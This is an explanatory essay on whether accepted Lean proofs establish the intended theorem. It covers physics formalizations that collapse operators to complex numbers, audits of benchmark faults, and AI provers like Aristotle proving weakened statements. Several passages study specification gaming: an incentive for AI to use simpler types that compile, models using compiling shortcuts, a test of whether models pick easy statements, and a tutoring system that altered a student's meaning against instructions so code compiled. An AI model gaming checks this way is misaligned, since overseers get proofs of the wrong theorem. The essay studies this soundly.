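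Sometimes an author has to assume mathematics too, because nobody has formalized the necessary theorem yet. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026), a project in quantum complexity theory, made an unproved premise an explicit hypothesis at one stage. This is legitimate, and number theorists similarly published theorems that assumed the Riemann hypothesis for decades. But hypotheses don't appear in the axiom list, and the paper warns that other checks and mathematical review have to catch such assumptions.

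Whether an assumption misleads readers therefore depends partly on how the author describes the result. A number theorist who assumes the Riemann hypothesis says so in the theorem. `C5_gauss_from_poisson` would be described as honestly if it were presented as a proof that two equations between real numbers imply a third.

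## What is proved when a physical quantity is replaced by a simpler object?

`distanceTraveled_eq`, the example from Yin and colleagues, proves only that a distance defined as ½at² equals ½at². The theorem `distance_from_rest` ends in the same formula, but it is about a trajectory x. Its hypotheses `hx` and `hv` make v the first derivative of x and a the second, while `hx0` and `hv0` are the initial conditions. The proof needs all four. The quantity v(t) − at has derivative a − a = 0 and starts at 0, so it stays 0 and v(t) = at. Then x(t) − ½at² has derivative v(t) − at = 0 and also starts at 0, so x(t) = ½at². Without `hv0`, the object could start with velocity v₀, and the formula would be wrong by v₀t.

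The definition has no such constraints. If it were at³/7, `rfl` would prove that the distance is at³/7. Yin and colleagues note that each declaration can look correct in isolation, so a reviewer reading the file line by line may find nothing to object to. The definition would be useful if another theorem derived `x t = distanceTraveled a t` from the four hypotheses, but without that theorem `distanceTraveled` is only a name for a formula.

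Some formal statements lie between these extremes. *Lean4Physics* (Li, Liu et al., 2025) presents a benchmark of 200 physics problems. One gives an object's position as 3t² − 2t and asks for its acceleration and initial velocity. A student could differentiate once and set t = 0 to get the initial velocity, −2, then differentiate again to get the acceleration, 6. The formal statement has one function for position and another for velocity, but no derivative connects them. A hypothesis gives the position as ½at² + v₀t, so the proof only has to match this with 3t² − 2t. Setting t = 1 and t = 2 gives two equations, ½a + v₀ = 1 and 2a + 2v₀ = 8, with the solution a = 6 and v₀ = −2.

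That is a fair translation if the exercise was to apply the formula for constant acceleration, but not if the exercise was to derive the formula. The benchmark also gives length, time and speed their own types instead of treating them all as plain real numbers, so Lean can reject a formula that adds a length to a time.

### Quantum operators as ordinary numbers

In the kinematics example, the formula was at least right. In quantum mechanics, a simpler object can produce a wrong one.

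The standard example is the harmonic oscillator, the quantum version of a mass on a spring. Its position q and momentum p are operators, which turn one function into another, and the order in which they act matters. In suitable units, qp − pq = i, which physicists write as [q, p] = i. They combine the two operators into a = (q + ip)/√2 and a† = (q − ip)/√2. The product a†a is the number operator, whose possible values 0, 1, 2 and so on count the oscillator's quanta of energy. To express it in terms of q and p, one multiplies out without changing the order of any product:

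| Step | a†a equals |
|---|---|
| Insert the definitions | ½(q − ip)(q + ip) |
| Multiply out | ½(q² + iqp − ipq + p²) |
| Collect the cross terms | ½(q² + p² + i(qp − pq)) |
| Use qp − pq = i | ½(q² + p² + i·i) |
| Use i² = −1 | ½(q² + p² − 1) |

The oscillator's energy is ½(q² + p²), which equals a†a + ½. Even with no quanta, the oscillator has energy ½. This zero-point energy comes entirely from the fact that q and p don't commute.

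FormalPhysics, the AI-assisted dataset of Meadows and colleagues, includes this operator. Without its proof, and with its abbreviations written out, the theorem amounts to this:

```lean
theorem number_operator_expand (q p : ℂ) :
    (q - I * p) / √2 * ((q + I * p) / √2) =
      (q ^ 2 + I * (q * p) - I * (p * q) + p ^ 2) / 2
```

The right-hand side keeps both cross terms, in the right order, and would be correct for operators too. But the first line declares q and p as complex numbers, which commute, so the cross terms cancel. Meadows and colleagues point out that nothing in the theorem enforces [q, p] = i. The dataset's code calls the first factor `adag`. For complex numbers, a† should be the complex conjugate of a, but this factor is the conjugate only if q and p are real.

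The dataset's theorem stops at the expansion. The next two theorems aren't from FormalPhysics, but they show where its choice of type leads. The first cancels the cross terms:

```lean
open Complex

theorem number_operator_scalars (q p : ℂ) :
    (q - I * p) * (q + I * p) / 2 = (q ^ 2 + p ^ 2) / 2 := by
  linear_combination (-(p ^ 2) / 2) * I_sq
```

`linear_combination` multiplies a known equation by a chosen factor and uses `ring` to check that the goal follows. Here the known equation is i² = −1, which `ring` doesn't use by itself because it treats i like any other variable. `ring` can cancel iqp against ipq without that equation.

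The theorem is true of complex numbers, but its formula lacks the −1 and therefore the zero-point energy. The number operator now equals the energy, so an oscillator without quanta would have no energy. The number of quanta is also no longer always a whole number, since q = 1 and p = 0 give half a quantum.

An author who noticed the missing −1 might add the commutation relation as a hypothesis:

```lean
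theorem number_operator_patched (q p : ℂ) (h : q * p - p * q = I) :
    (q - I * p) * (q + I * p) / 2 = (q ^ 2 + p ^ 2 - 1) / 2 := by
  exfalso
  apply I_ne_zero
  rw [← h]
  ring
```

The theorem is vacuous, even though its hypothesis and conclusion now match the textbook symbol for symbol. For all complex numbers, qp − pq is 0, so `h` amounts to 0 = i. The same four-line proof would work with + 1,000,000 in place of − 1.

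A careful reader would notice the `exfalso` in this proof, but another valid proof follows the textbook derivation. It multiplies out, replaces qp − pq with i, and simplifies. It never derives `False`, and it uses `h` where a physicist would, so neither a close reading of the proof nor a search for unused hypotheses would reveal the fault. The only visible sign is the `ℂ` in the first line.

### Which objects can satisfy the commutation relation?

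Matrices are an obvious thing to try next because they generally don't commute, but they fail too. The trace of a matrix, the sum of its diagonal entries, is the same for qp as for pq, so qp − pq has trace 0. *Applications of a Commutation Formula II* (2026) notes that the n × n matrix with i along its diagonal has trace ni. For 2 × 2 matrices, the relation would therefore require 0 = 2i.

Bounded operators, which can't stretch any vector by more than some fixed factor, don't work either. Nayak (2018), in *Matrix algebras over algebras of unbounded operators*, rules them out using the spectrum, which generalises the eigenvalues of a matrix. Apart from 0, qp and pq have the same spectrum. But if qp = pq + i, the spectrum of qp is that of pq moved up by i. So if λ is in the spectrum of pq, then so are λ + i, λ + 2i and so on without end (or λ − i, λ − 2i and so on, if the first sequence would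 reach 0). The spectrum of a bounded operator doesn't extend to infinity, so q and p can't both be bounded.

In the standard solution, q multiplies a function by x, and p takes its derivative and multiplies it by −i. For a function f, this gives (qp − pq)f = −ixf′ + i(xf)′ = if, as required. But not every function in the usual space of quantum states has a derivative, and multiplying by x can take a function out of that space, so one has to keep track of which functions each operator applies to. Nayak calls this "an arduous task".

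PhysLean, a Lean library for physics, avoids much of this work by using Schwartz functions, which are smooth functions that fall to zero, along with all their derivatives, faster than any power of x grows. The position and momentum operators each turn a Schwartz function into another one, so they can act in any order and any number of times. In *d-dimensional quantum operators*, Loges (2026) was extending the library's one-dimensional operators to more dimensions in January, and Joseph Tooby-Smith advised defining each component directly as a linear map. According to PhysLean's *Documentation Verification Report*, the library already has a theorem on the commutator of position and momentum in one dimension. Authors who use these operators can therefore cite the relation as a proved result instead of assuming it.

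| Type of q and p | Can qp − pq = i hold? |
|---|---|
| Complex numbers | No, the left side is always 0 |
| n × n matrices | No, the traces differ |
| Bounded operators | No, the spectrum would be unbounded |
| Linear maps on Schwartz functions | Yes |

A theorem about the number operator doesn't have to mention Schwartz functions at all. It can cover every algebra, meaning every system in which one can add, multiply, and scale by complex numbers:

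```lean
theorem number_operator {A : Type*} [Ring A] [Algebra ℂ A] (q p : A)
    (h : q * p - p * q = I • (1 : A)) :
    (q - I • p) * (q + I • p) = q ^ 2 + p ^ 2 - 1
```

Both sides are twice the number operator, to avoid fractions. The theorem isn't vacuous, because the operators on Schwartz functions satisfy `h`. Replacing `A` with a type of matrices would make it vacuous again.

With this typing, `ring` would have failed to cancel the cross terms. In an April 2024 thread in the Zulip Chat Archive, where a user had taken `Ring` to mean a commutative ring, Johan Commelin showed that the related tactic `ring_nf` fails even on x + y = y + x if the system is declared as a `Ring`. Mathlib has `noncomm_ring` for systems where multiplication need not commute, but its documentation, *The noncomm_ring tactic*, describes it as rudimentary. An author who declares the right type therefore loses the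 convenient tactic, which gives an AI system credited only for accepted code an incentive to use `ℂ` instead.

### Four kinds of drift in 200 physics problems

The number operator problem comes from FormalPhysics, a set of 200 university-level problems, mostly in quantum mechanics and electromagnetism. Meadows and colleagues sampled equation-only derivations, and GPT-5.1 turned each into a written question with a full solution. GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.5 then wrote the Lean code and revised it until it compiled. One physics expert supervised the work, which took a month and cost about $50.

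The expert didn't need much experience with Lean. Once a batch of code compiled, the model responded to a fixed prompt by assessing how well the code matched the written solutions, and the expert decided whether that analysis was acceptable. If not, the model revised the code, for up to three rounds. The expert therefore checked faithfulness largely by judging the model's account of its own code. The model was also instructed to model the physics explicitly and to prefer `calc` blocks to `simp`, but it still declared operators as complex numbers.

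All 200 formal proofs compile, with no `sorry` and no added axioms. An AI judge, GPT-4.1-mini, found that 72% of the formal statements preserve the logic of the written problem and 72.5% represent its mathematical objects accurately, the lowest scores among the seven datasets it judged. The physics statements are more complicated than most, averaging 6.4 mathematical or physical objects each, but that doesn't fully explain the low scores. Herald-Proof, a dataset based on Mathlib, averages 6.6 objects per statement, and the judge found the logic preserved in 94.5% of its examples. Herald's ordinary-language text was added to existing Lean code, so nobody had to find a formal object for each thing in the text.

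Meadows and colleagues call the differences between the written and formal versions "drift" and distinguish four kinds. A problem can have more than one kind, so the shares overlap.

| Kind of drift | What changes | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notational collapse | Physics notation becomes a simpler mathematical object | Over 75% of quantum proofs | A quantum state becomes a complex number |
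| Abstraction elevation | An abstract algebraic fact replaces a calculation | About 25% of all proofs | An integral for potential energy becomes x − 0 = x |
| Proof strategy substitution | The proof takes a different route from the written solution | About 33% of all proofs | The proof differentiates two equal functions and concludes that their derivatives are equal |
| Implicit premise selection | An unstated assumption becomes a hypothesis | About 25% of all proofs | An expression under a square root must be positive |

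They consider notational collapse the most severe. In their example, a state |Ψ⟩, a vector in a space of possibly infinite dimension, became the single complex number Ψ. The written solution integrates over all positions and uses the rules for combining such vectors, but the Lean proof shows only that a complex number times its conjugate is its absolute value squared.

A different proof strategy isn't a specification error, because the formal statement can still be faithful. The added premises are usually an improvement. One problem involves differentiating a Lagrangian (the function from which physicists derive a system's equations of motion) that contains a square root. The formal version requires the expression under the root to be positive, a condition the written solution leaves out. A square root has no ordinary derivative at 0, so the condition specifies where the formula holds and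 keeps the statement from relying on Lean's default values. Meadows and colleagues rate such examples above the originals if they have no other drift, but only 2% qualify.

### The potential energy of a charge

Abstraction elevation can leave very little of a problem. One of the written problems is about a charge q in an electric field. Its potential energy at a distance r is the work needed to bring it there from infinitely far away, which is an integral of the electric force along the path. The electric potential φ is the potential energy per unit of charge, with φ = 0 at infinity, so the answer is U = qφ(r). The complete Lean version is:

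```lean
theorem C3_potential_energy_from_reference (q r : ℝ) (phi : ℝ → ℝ) :
    q * (phi r - 0) = q * phi r := by
  simpa [sub_zero]
```

The 0 replaces the potential at infinity. The code contains no force, path or integral. `phi` can be any function, including one that grows without limit far from the origin, so the 0 has no connection with `phi`. As Meadows and colleagues put it, Lean has verified that x − 0 = x.

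A faithful version for motion along a line needs an electric field E and its relation to φ:

```lean
theorem potential_energy (q r : ℝ) (φ E : ℝ → ℝ)
    (hE : ContinuousOn E (Set.Ici r))
    (hφ : ∀ x ≥ r, HasDerivAt φ (-E x) x)
    (hlim : Filter.Tendsto φ Filter.atTop (nhds 0)) :
    Filter.Tendsto (fun R => ∫ x in r..R, q * E x)
      Filter.atTop (nhds (q * φ r))
```

The integral is the work the field does on the charge as it moves from r out to R, which equals the work needed to bring it back. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the integral equals q(φ(r) − φ(R)). `hlim` requires φ(R) to approach 0 as R grows, so the integral approaches qφ(r). The hypotheses apply only from r outwards because the field of a point charge is infinite at that point charge.

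Other problems in the dataset lose less of the physics when formalized. In one, the task is to find the work done against gravity in moving a mass m from a distance r₀ to infinity, which is the integral of GMm/r² and equals GMm/r₀. The Lean theorem states that GMm(1/r₀ − 1/R) approaches GMm/r₀ as R grows. Taking this limit is a real step in the calculation, but the theorem starts from the already evaluated integral, and the inverse-square force doesn't appear in it.

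Another problem asks for the part of a function's gradient that points away from the origin, which is the derivative of the function in that direction. The Lean statement contains no function or derivatives, only a sum of three vectors with arbitrary numbers as coefficients. The proof shows that taking the dot product of this sum with a unit vector at right angles to the other two gives that vector's coefficient. This is the final step of the written solution, but the Lean proof leaves out the harder part before it, the formula for the gradient in spherical coordinates. The Gauss's law theorem has the same fault because it leaves out the divergence theorem.

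*Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026) describes a project to formalize the mathematics of quantum systems with many parts. In one chapter, about 240 lines of written mathematics became about 650 lines of Lean, whereas the potential-energy problem was reduced from an integral to a single use of `sub_zero`. The tensor-network project still produced valid proofs of statements weaker than the intended ones. Some proofs assumed structure that the theorem was supposed to derive, and some used definitions that left out intended cases.

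### Is code that compiles more likely to be faithful?

Meadows and colleagues also tested how well five models could translate the 200 written problems into formal statements without human help. The models could leave the proofs as `sorry`, so compiling meant only that Lean could make sense of the statement. These are the results of a single attempt per problem:

| Model | Compiles | Logic preserved, GPT judge | Logic preserved, second judge |
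|---|---|---|---|
| Kimina-7B | 51.5% | 10.5% | 14.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 14.5% | 76.5% | 28.0% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-7B | 13.0% | 27.5% | 13.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 4.5% | 73.0% | 12.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 1.0% | 24.0% | 9.0% |

The extreme case is Kimina-7B, a small model built for autoformalization. Its statements compiled far more often than any other model's, but the GPT judge gave them the lowest marks for faithfulness, with 9.5% for representing the mathematical objects and 6.5% for general code quality. Meadows and colleagues conclude that the model uses shortcuts that compile but don't capture the physics. Across the models, the correlation between compiling and the judge's average score was 0.0 when rounded to one decimal place.

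Their term "trade-off" isn't quite right. If models had to give up faithfulness to get code to compile, the correlation would be negative. The same study shows that a model can improve at one without getting worse at the other. When GPT-OSS-20B worked as an agent, running Lean and repairing its code, 31% of its statements compiled and its score for preserving the logic stayed at 72.5%.

The finding is also weaker than it sounds. A comparison of only five models in two settings could miss even a fairly strong relation in either direction. And because the correlation is across models, it suggests that one can't pick the more faithful model by its compilation rate, but it doesn't show whether a given model's statements that compile are more or less faithful than those that don't.

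### How reliable are the figures?

The share of statements judged faithful depends heavily on which model is judging. The second judge, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, was far stricter than the first, scoring GPT-5.1 at 28% for preserving the logic, compared with 76.5% from the GPT judge. It also ranked Kimina-7B second on that measure, although Kimina still scored low on the others. The two judges agreed more often than chance, but the correlation between their verdicts was only 0.28 to 0.37. Both ranked GPT-5.1 first on every measure, so its first place is more trustworthy than any of the percentages.

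Meadows and colleagues report no scores from the second judge for the finished FormalPhysics dataset, so the 72% comes from the more lenient judge alone. That figure is also hard to reconcile with their own analysis. The GPT judge found the mathematical objects misrepresented in 27.5% of the dataset, while notational collapse affects over 75% of the quantum proofs. If quantum mechanics makes up more than about 37% of the problems, the judge must have passed some collapsed proofs. That wouldn't be surprising, since the number-operator theorem differs from its textbook original only in a type. Mei and Douglas similarly saw AI judges accept a vacuous theorem about the Fresnel integral.

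The 72% therefore probably overestimates the share of statements a careful physicist would accept. It also describes one expert's work with models that are now a year old, and newer models may do better. The examples don't depend on any judge, because anyone can read the code and see that it contains no integral.

Meadows and colleagues blame gaps in Mathlib for both the assumed divergence theorem and the drift in quantum mechanics. This is a poor explanation for the number operator, which needs only a ring where multiplication doesn't commute. Mathlib has had such rings for years, and another FormalPhysics theorem, on how observables change over time, uses a general algebra of this kind. The potential-energy problem needs the fundamental theorem of calculus, which Mathlib also has.

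The project's goal may have mattered as much as the library. Meadows and colleagues set out to produce compiling code for all 200 problems, and they could reach that goal by using a simpler object where a faithful version was hard to write. Yin and colleagues made different choices for AxQM, their collection of proof tasks from a quantum computing textbook. They couldn't express the inner product they needed for systems with several parts in Mathlib, so they changed 24 of its files. They also limited the collection to finite-dimensional systems, where every operator is a matrix and no position and momentum operators can satisfy [q, p] = i. They formalized 505 of the 687 items they extracted from the book, leaving out statements about infinite-dimensional quantum mechanics, among others.

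## How often does an accepted proof establish the wrong theorem?

In FormalPhysics, an AI judge found that 28% of the formal statements did not preserve the logic of the written problem. Audits of other collections have produced figures from under 2% to 60%. Much of the spread comes from differences in what the auditors counted.

Some papers count unfaithful formal statements, while others count accepted proofs of unfaithful statements. An unfaithful statement that is false adds only to the first count, because it has no proof. One that is too weak can add to both, and weak statements tend to be over-represented among accepted proofs because they are easier to prove. Converting one rate into the other requires knowing how the statements are wrong and how good the prover is.

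### Faults in benchmark statements

Most audits look at benchmarks, the collections of formal statements that developers use to test provers. Ammanamanchi and colleagues examined five widely used ones. Some circulate in several versions, so the audit covers 13 files with 10,318 problems in all. Programs written in Lean searched the statements for known hazards. When a program came to a division a / b, for example, it tried to prove b ≠ 0 from the theorem's hypotheses, and it issued a warning if it couldn't. The result was 4,833 warnings, of which these were the main kinds:

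| Hazard | Warnings |
|---|---|
| Possible division by zero | 1,518 |
| Subtraction of natural numbers that may stop at 0 | 796 |
| Functions such as √ and log, possibly outside their domain | 540 |
| Division of whole numbers that may round | 538 |
| Added axioms | 199 |
| A concrete counterexample to the statement | 79 |

Not every warning marks an error in the statement. Ammanamanchi and colleagues labelled 55 warnings from one benchmark by hand and found that in 13 cases the statement did rule out the bad input, but in a form the program couldn't detect. Even when a condition really is missing, the omission may be harmless. For example, (a + b)/c = a/c + b/c holds in Lean even without the condition c ≠ 0, because Lean defines division by zero as 0.

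Dividing 4,833 by 10,318 doesn't give an error rate either, because one statement can trigger several warnings and the files overlap. Seven of the 13 files are versions of miniF2F, the school-level competition benchmark. Two of these contain the same formal statements, split differently into training and test problems, so the total counts the same 74 warnings twice. The "lite" version of FormalMATH is a selection from the full version, so its 213 warnings are probably counted twice too.

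Of the findings, 398 have a machine-checked certificate that something is wrong, such as a counterexample or a contradiction between hypotheses. Half of these, 199, are axiom declarations in one dataset, ProverBench. An axiom in a benchmark file is a serious fault, since a prover can cite it instead of proving anything. But it isn't a mistranslation, and it may be true. The example in the paper assumes that −a/(1 + a) > −1 whenever a > −1, which is correct and easy to prove. Of the other 199 certified faults, 141 are in the full version of FormalMATH, or about one for every 39 problems. These counts cover only faults that a simple program can prove, and the audit doesn't estimate how many others there are.

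Many certified faults make a statement false, which lowers the prover's score but can't produce an accepted proof of the wrong theorem. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested two small, older provers, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B and Kimina-Prover-8B, on 20 such problems from four datasets. Neither solved any of the originals, which were unprovable. After the researchers corrected the statements by hand, DeepSeek-Prover solved three and Kimina-Prover solved two. A current model would presumably solve more of the corrected problems.

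Weak statements have the opposite effect and raise pass rates. ProofNet#, a corrected edition of the ProofNet benchmark of undergraduate textbook exercises, strengthens some statements that were too weak. The provers had lower pass rates on it, although the paper gives no figures. A benchmark with both kinds of fault can therefore produce a plausible overall score because the errors partly cancel.

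*Ground False*, a more thorough audit of ProofNet, found that of 367 statements, 104 are false and another 100 are unfaithful without being false, so 56% are unfaithful in total. A perfect prover could prove at most the 263 statements that aren't false, and 100 of those proofs, or 38%, would establish the wrong theorem.

*Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (2026) describes one of the unfaithful statements. The exercise is about vector spaces over either the real or the complex numbers, but the formal version, which had been in the benchmark since 2023, covers only the complex case. A proof of the formal version would be correct and would look complete, but it would omit the real case.

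The *Ground False* audit applied the same procedure to six other benchmarks and found that between 4.8% and 60.0% of the statements in each were unfaithful. It attributes the differences mainly to how carefully people had curated each benchmark.

### Valid proofs of doubtful statements

The *ProofGate* audit covers 635 finished proofs of miniF2F problems, 438 by DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and 197 by Kimina-Prover-72B. All 635 pass the kernel check if we also trust Lean's compiler. If we allow only the three standard axioms, 11 of Kimina's proofs fail because they use `native_decide`. The audit did not find any of the 11 results to be false.

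The same audit classes 15.2% of DeepSeek's items from the test half of miniF2F as misaligned, meaning that the formal statement doesn't seem to match the problem in words. This figure is much less reliable than the kernel result. It comes from similarity scores computed with SBERT, a language model that converts each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. These scores can easily miss a small change with large consequences. For example, Buzzard's false version of Fermat's Last Theorem looks almost the same as the correct one. Conversely, a faithful statement in unfamiliar notation may score low. The percentage also depends on how much similarity the auditors required.

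The 15.2% is within 1.2 percentage points of a rate that expert annotators found in another project, ReForm. This is weak evidence that the score picks out the right items, because two reviewers can each reject 15% of the items without rejecting any of the same ones.

*miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025), a stricter review of miniF2F, reports a far higher figure, with discrepancies between the words and the code in more than half of the problems. It also corrected simplifications that a more lenient reader might accept. Using the best models of the time, the review tested the whole route from a problem in words to an accepted proof of the right statement on the uncorrected benchmark. The published success rates of 97% for translation and 69% for proving would give about 67% if the two were independent. The actual rate was about 36%, and the paper attributes a considerable part of the drop to the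 discrepancies.

*ProofGate* includes no results for a third prover, Goedel-Prover-V2, because the miniF2F "proofs" its developers had released were only the problem statements, with `sorry` in place of each proof. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) ran a small version of the prover on four benchmarks, checked the axiom list of every proof that compiled, and found no hidden gaps, so the missing proofs don't mean that the prover fails.

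These provers got their statements from a benchmark, so the misaligned statements are the benchmark's errors rather than the provers'. The risk of proving the wrong theorem is greater when the AI system also writes the statement.

### When the AI system also writes the statement

Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, takes a mathematical problem in words or rough Lean code and returns a finished Lean file. *From 2.8% to 100%* (January 2026) reports that the mathematician Igor Rivin gave it 80 problems from a classic analysis textbook by Pólya and Szegő, and that it returned accepted proofs for all 80. The report praises Aristotle's ability to correct errors in the statements it received.

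By March the test had grown to 823 problems, and Rivin (2026), in *From 67% to 97%*, also checked whether Aristotle had proved the right theorems. Aristotle had produced complete proofs for 97.6% of the problems, but only 67.3% of the formal statements were correct. Between 31% and 34% of the accepted proofs therefore established something other than the intended result, depending on how many of the problems without complete proofs also had incorrect statements.

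One problem was to prove that weights of 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on can balance any whole-number weight in exactly one way, using both pans of the scales. To balance 5, for example, you put the 9 in one pan and the 3 and the 1 in the other, next to the object. Aristotle proved that there is always a way but not that there is only one. In another problem, about counting the solutions of ax + by = n, it defined the count and proved some helper lemmas but never stated the main theorem. A reader who looks for that theorem will notice it is missing, but the missing half of the weighing problem is easier to overlook because the file does contain a theorem about weights.

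The 67.3% figure warrants caution. Rivin offers a competing tool, which the same post advertises and ranks first, with 97.4% of statements correct. The post doesn't identify who judged the statements. A companion report from three days earlier, *Polya-Szego Lean 4 Formalization Benchmark*, used a single AI judge, Claude Opus 4.6, which was also one of the seven models tested. The report covers 317 problems, 64 of which had corrupted text, mostly from scanning errors.

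Corrupted text probably doesn't explain Aristotle's result. Rivin's own tool worked on the same 823 problems, and if the judging was even-handed, it could hardly have reached 97.4% if many of them were unreadable. But the scores depend heavily on how missing answers are counted. GPT-5.4 scored 38.3% on 222 clean problems in the companion report, but 85.2% in the later post. In the smaller test, 122 of its answers never arrived because of technical failures, and the report counted them as unsuccessful. Of the 100 that did arrive, 85 were correct. Rivin has published the problems and all the evaluations, so others can check the verdicts.

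In the companion report, all seven models also failed to formalize equidistribution correctly. A sequence of numbers between 0 and 1 is equidistributed if the fraction of its terms in each interval approaches the interval's length, so an interval of length 0.3 gets about 30% of the terms. The most common mistake was to divide the number of terms in the interval by the total number of terms as natural numbers, which Lean rounds down to 0 unless every term is in the interval.

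In a second estimate, from *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026), only about 43% of proved statements are faithful to the original problem. The paper uses Lean to check answers to problems written in natural language. The estimate is rough, because an automatic classifier sorted the 314 proved statements into types and one person then read only 45 examples, with as few as six for some types. For a problem whose answer is 129, one formal statement was only that there is a number n with n > 125 and n = 129, which would still be true if the answer to the problem were 130.

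*Beyond Correctness* (2026) has an even smaller sample. Its first author checked seven successful formalizations of theorems from research papers and found four faithful. Of the other three, one proved only one direction of an "if and only if", and another had a `sorry` inside its central definition.

A model that can choose its own statement might deliberately pick an easy one to be sure of a proof. Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026), in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, tested GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 for this on 303 logic problems where the models had to write the axioms themselves. Between 87% and 99% of the code compiled, and the study found no evidence of systematic gaming. Both models are from 2025 and the problems were logic puzzles, so the result may not hold for current systems or for research mathematics.

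Translation can also change a statement's meaning because the code has to compile. *LeanSide* (2026) presents a tutoring system that translates each step of a student's proof into Lean. Experts judged the translation unfaithful for 18 of 1,038 correct steps (about 2%) and 22 of 117 incorrect ones (about 19%). In 12 cases the student had made a small mistake, such as leaving out a transpose and so multiplying matrices of incompatible sizes. The faulty step wouldn't compile, so the system revised the translation until it did, which removed the mistake. It did this despite instructions to keep the student's meaning even if it was wrong.

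### Do experts and newer models make fewer mistakes?

Most of these figures come from old benchmarks or from models that their developers have since replaced. The best recent data on human experts come from Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026), in *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*. The team, which includes Kevin Buzzard, spent ten months formalizing by hand the statements of the main results of 50 papers from the Annals, a leading mathematics journal. They mostly chose papers whose results were relatively easy to state in Lean, and they reviewed each formalization in depth. When they then had two late-2026 models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, search for errors, the models found real mistakes in 11 of the 50 formalizations.

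In another seven cases, the published paper itself had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the theorem is false. One paper bounds a positive quantity by a multiple of log ℓ, which fails when ℓ = 1 because log 1 = 0.

The team fixed all the known errors before releasing the dataset. Nobody has found another since, even though AI systems had proved 40 of the 50 statements by early October. This is some evidence that none of the statements is false, but less evidence that none is slightly too weak.

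*M2F* (2026) describes a system that translates whole textbooks. Its developers checked by hand every AI-written statement that they used as a target for proofs, and found nothing to correct. The system may be that good at textbook material, but specialists overlooked mistakes in 11 of 50 statements that they wrote and reviewed themselves, so the developers' check could have missed errors too.

*Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) tests formal statements without a human judge, using 626 competition-style problems that each have exactly one answer. If Lean accepts one proof that a problem's answer is 12 and another that it is 15, the formal statement must be wrong. Lean accepted conflicting answers for 1.8% of the problems when GPT-5.6 Sol, a late-2026 model, wrote the statements.

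The true error rate is probably higher than 1.8%, because the method only catches statements loose enough to allow two different answers, and only if the provers find both proofs. It misses false statements and those that drop half of the question but still have a unique answer. Still, 1.8% is low enough to suggest that current models rarely produce such loose statements for competition problems. We can infer little from it about research mathematics or physics, where the definitions are longer and the library covers less.

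### Erdős problem 124

The best-known case of an AI system proving an unexpectedly easy version of a problem is problem 124 on Thomas Bloom's website, which collects the hundreds of open problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In November 2025 Boris Alexeev of Harmonic gave it to the AI system Aristotle. The AI did not mistranslate the problem, because Alexeev used an existing Lean statement from Formal Conjectures, a library of open problems that Google DeepMind maintains. Aristotle found a proof within hours, without human help.

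The problem concerns a set of whole numbers d, all at least 3, for which the fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1. The numbers 3, 4 and 7 qualify, because 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. The question is whether every sufficiently large whole number is a sum of distinct powers of numbers in the set, as 20 = 3² + 4 + 7 is for 3, 4 and 7.

In the version that Aristotle solved, 1 counts as a power of each number, since d⁰ = 1. The powers of 3, 4 and 7, in order, are then 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, 27 and so on. Each number on this list is at most 1 more than the sum of all the earlier ones. (The numbers before 16, for instance, add up to 26.) If a list starts with 1 and has this property, its sums include every positive whole number. This result is known as Brown's criterion.

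The condition on the fractions guarantees the property for every permitted set. If x is the next power on the list, the earlier powers of each d add up to at least (x − 1)/(d − 1). The condition then implies that the earlier powers of all the d's together add up to at least x − 1, and the property follows by Brown's criterion.

The harder version comes from a 1996 paper by Erdős and three colleagues. It requires the numbers to have no common factor and excludes small powers, including 1. Without the 1s the list begins 3, 4, 7, so the argument fails at the first step. Aristotle's proof doesn't seem to apply to this version.

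Nguyễn (2025) asked on Lean's chat forum, in *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, whether the result was a big deal. Buzzard replied that somebody who knew the problem should first confirm that the statement was right, and pointed out how short the solution was. Bloom then explained that Erdős had also asked the easier version, in two fairly obscure problem collections from 1997, so the proof settled a question Erdős had posed. Bloom thought Erdős might have meant the harder version and written it down wrongly, but called this pure speculation. The mathematician Terence Tao was more definite, writing that Erdős had omitted "a key hypothesis", according to a quotation in Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle*.

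Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe the episode as a misformalization that went unnoticed until an AI system found a trivial proof. That description is a little unfair to the people who wrote the code. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), the paper about the library, distinguishes translation errors from errors in the source, where the text doesn't say what its author intended. Problem 124 is at most an error in the source. (The Lean statement did contain an unintended extra hypothesis, but Aristotle's proof didn't use it.) Comparing the code with the 1997 wording would not have revealed the problem. To notice it, someone had to know the 1996 paper or wonder why a problem that had been open for decades had such a short solution.

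Similar questions of interpretation came up when another AI system attempted all 353 Erdős statements then in the library and resolved nine. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, note that the nine statements belong to seven problems, of which only four were unambiguously solved. For one of the others, the system proved the statement under one meaning of "density" and disproved it under another, and the statement is still open under a third. For another problem, it resolved only a variant.

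Browning and colleagues report that by October 2026, the maintainers of Formal Conjectures had merged 511 corrections to misformalized statements in a library of 3,604. These numbers don't give an error rate, because a statement may need more than one correction and some errors remain undiscovered. The maintainers also run provers across the whole library to find proofs and disproofs, and when they inspect the successes by hand, they mostly find misformalized statements.

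This is to be expected with open problems, even if most statements are faithful. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 statements contain a mistake that makes them easy to prove, and that a prover can solve 1% of the rest. It will produce about 60 accepted proofs, and 50 of them will establish the wrong theorem. With textbook exercises, where a good prover can solve nearly everything, the same 50 mistakes would affect only about 5% of the accepted proofs.

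## Does accepted code vouch for the written derivation it accompanies?

Even if a formal statement is faithful and Lean has accepted its proof, the paper that comes with the code can still contain mistakes. Lean checks the proof in the code, which may have little in common with the proof in the paper.

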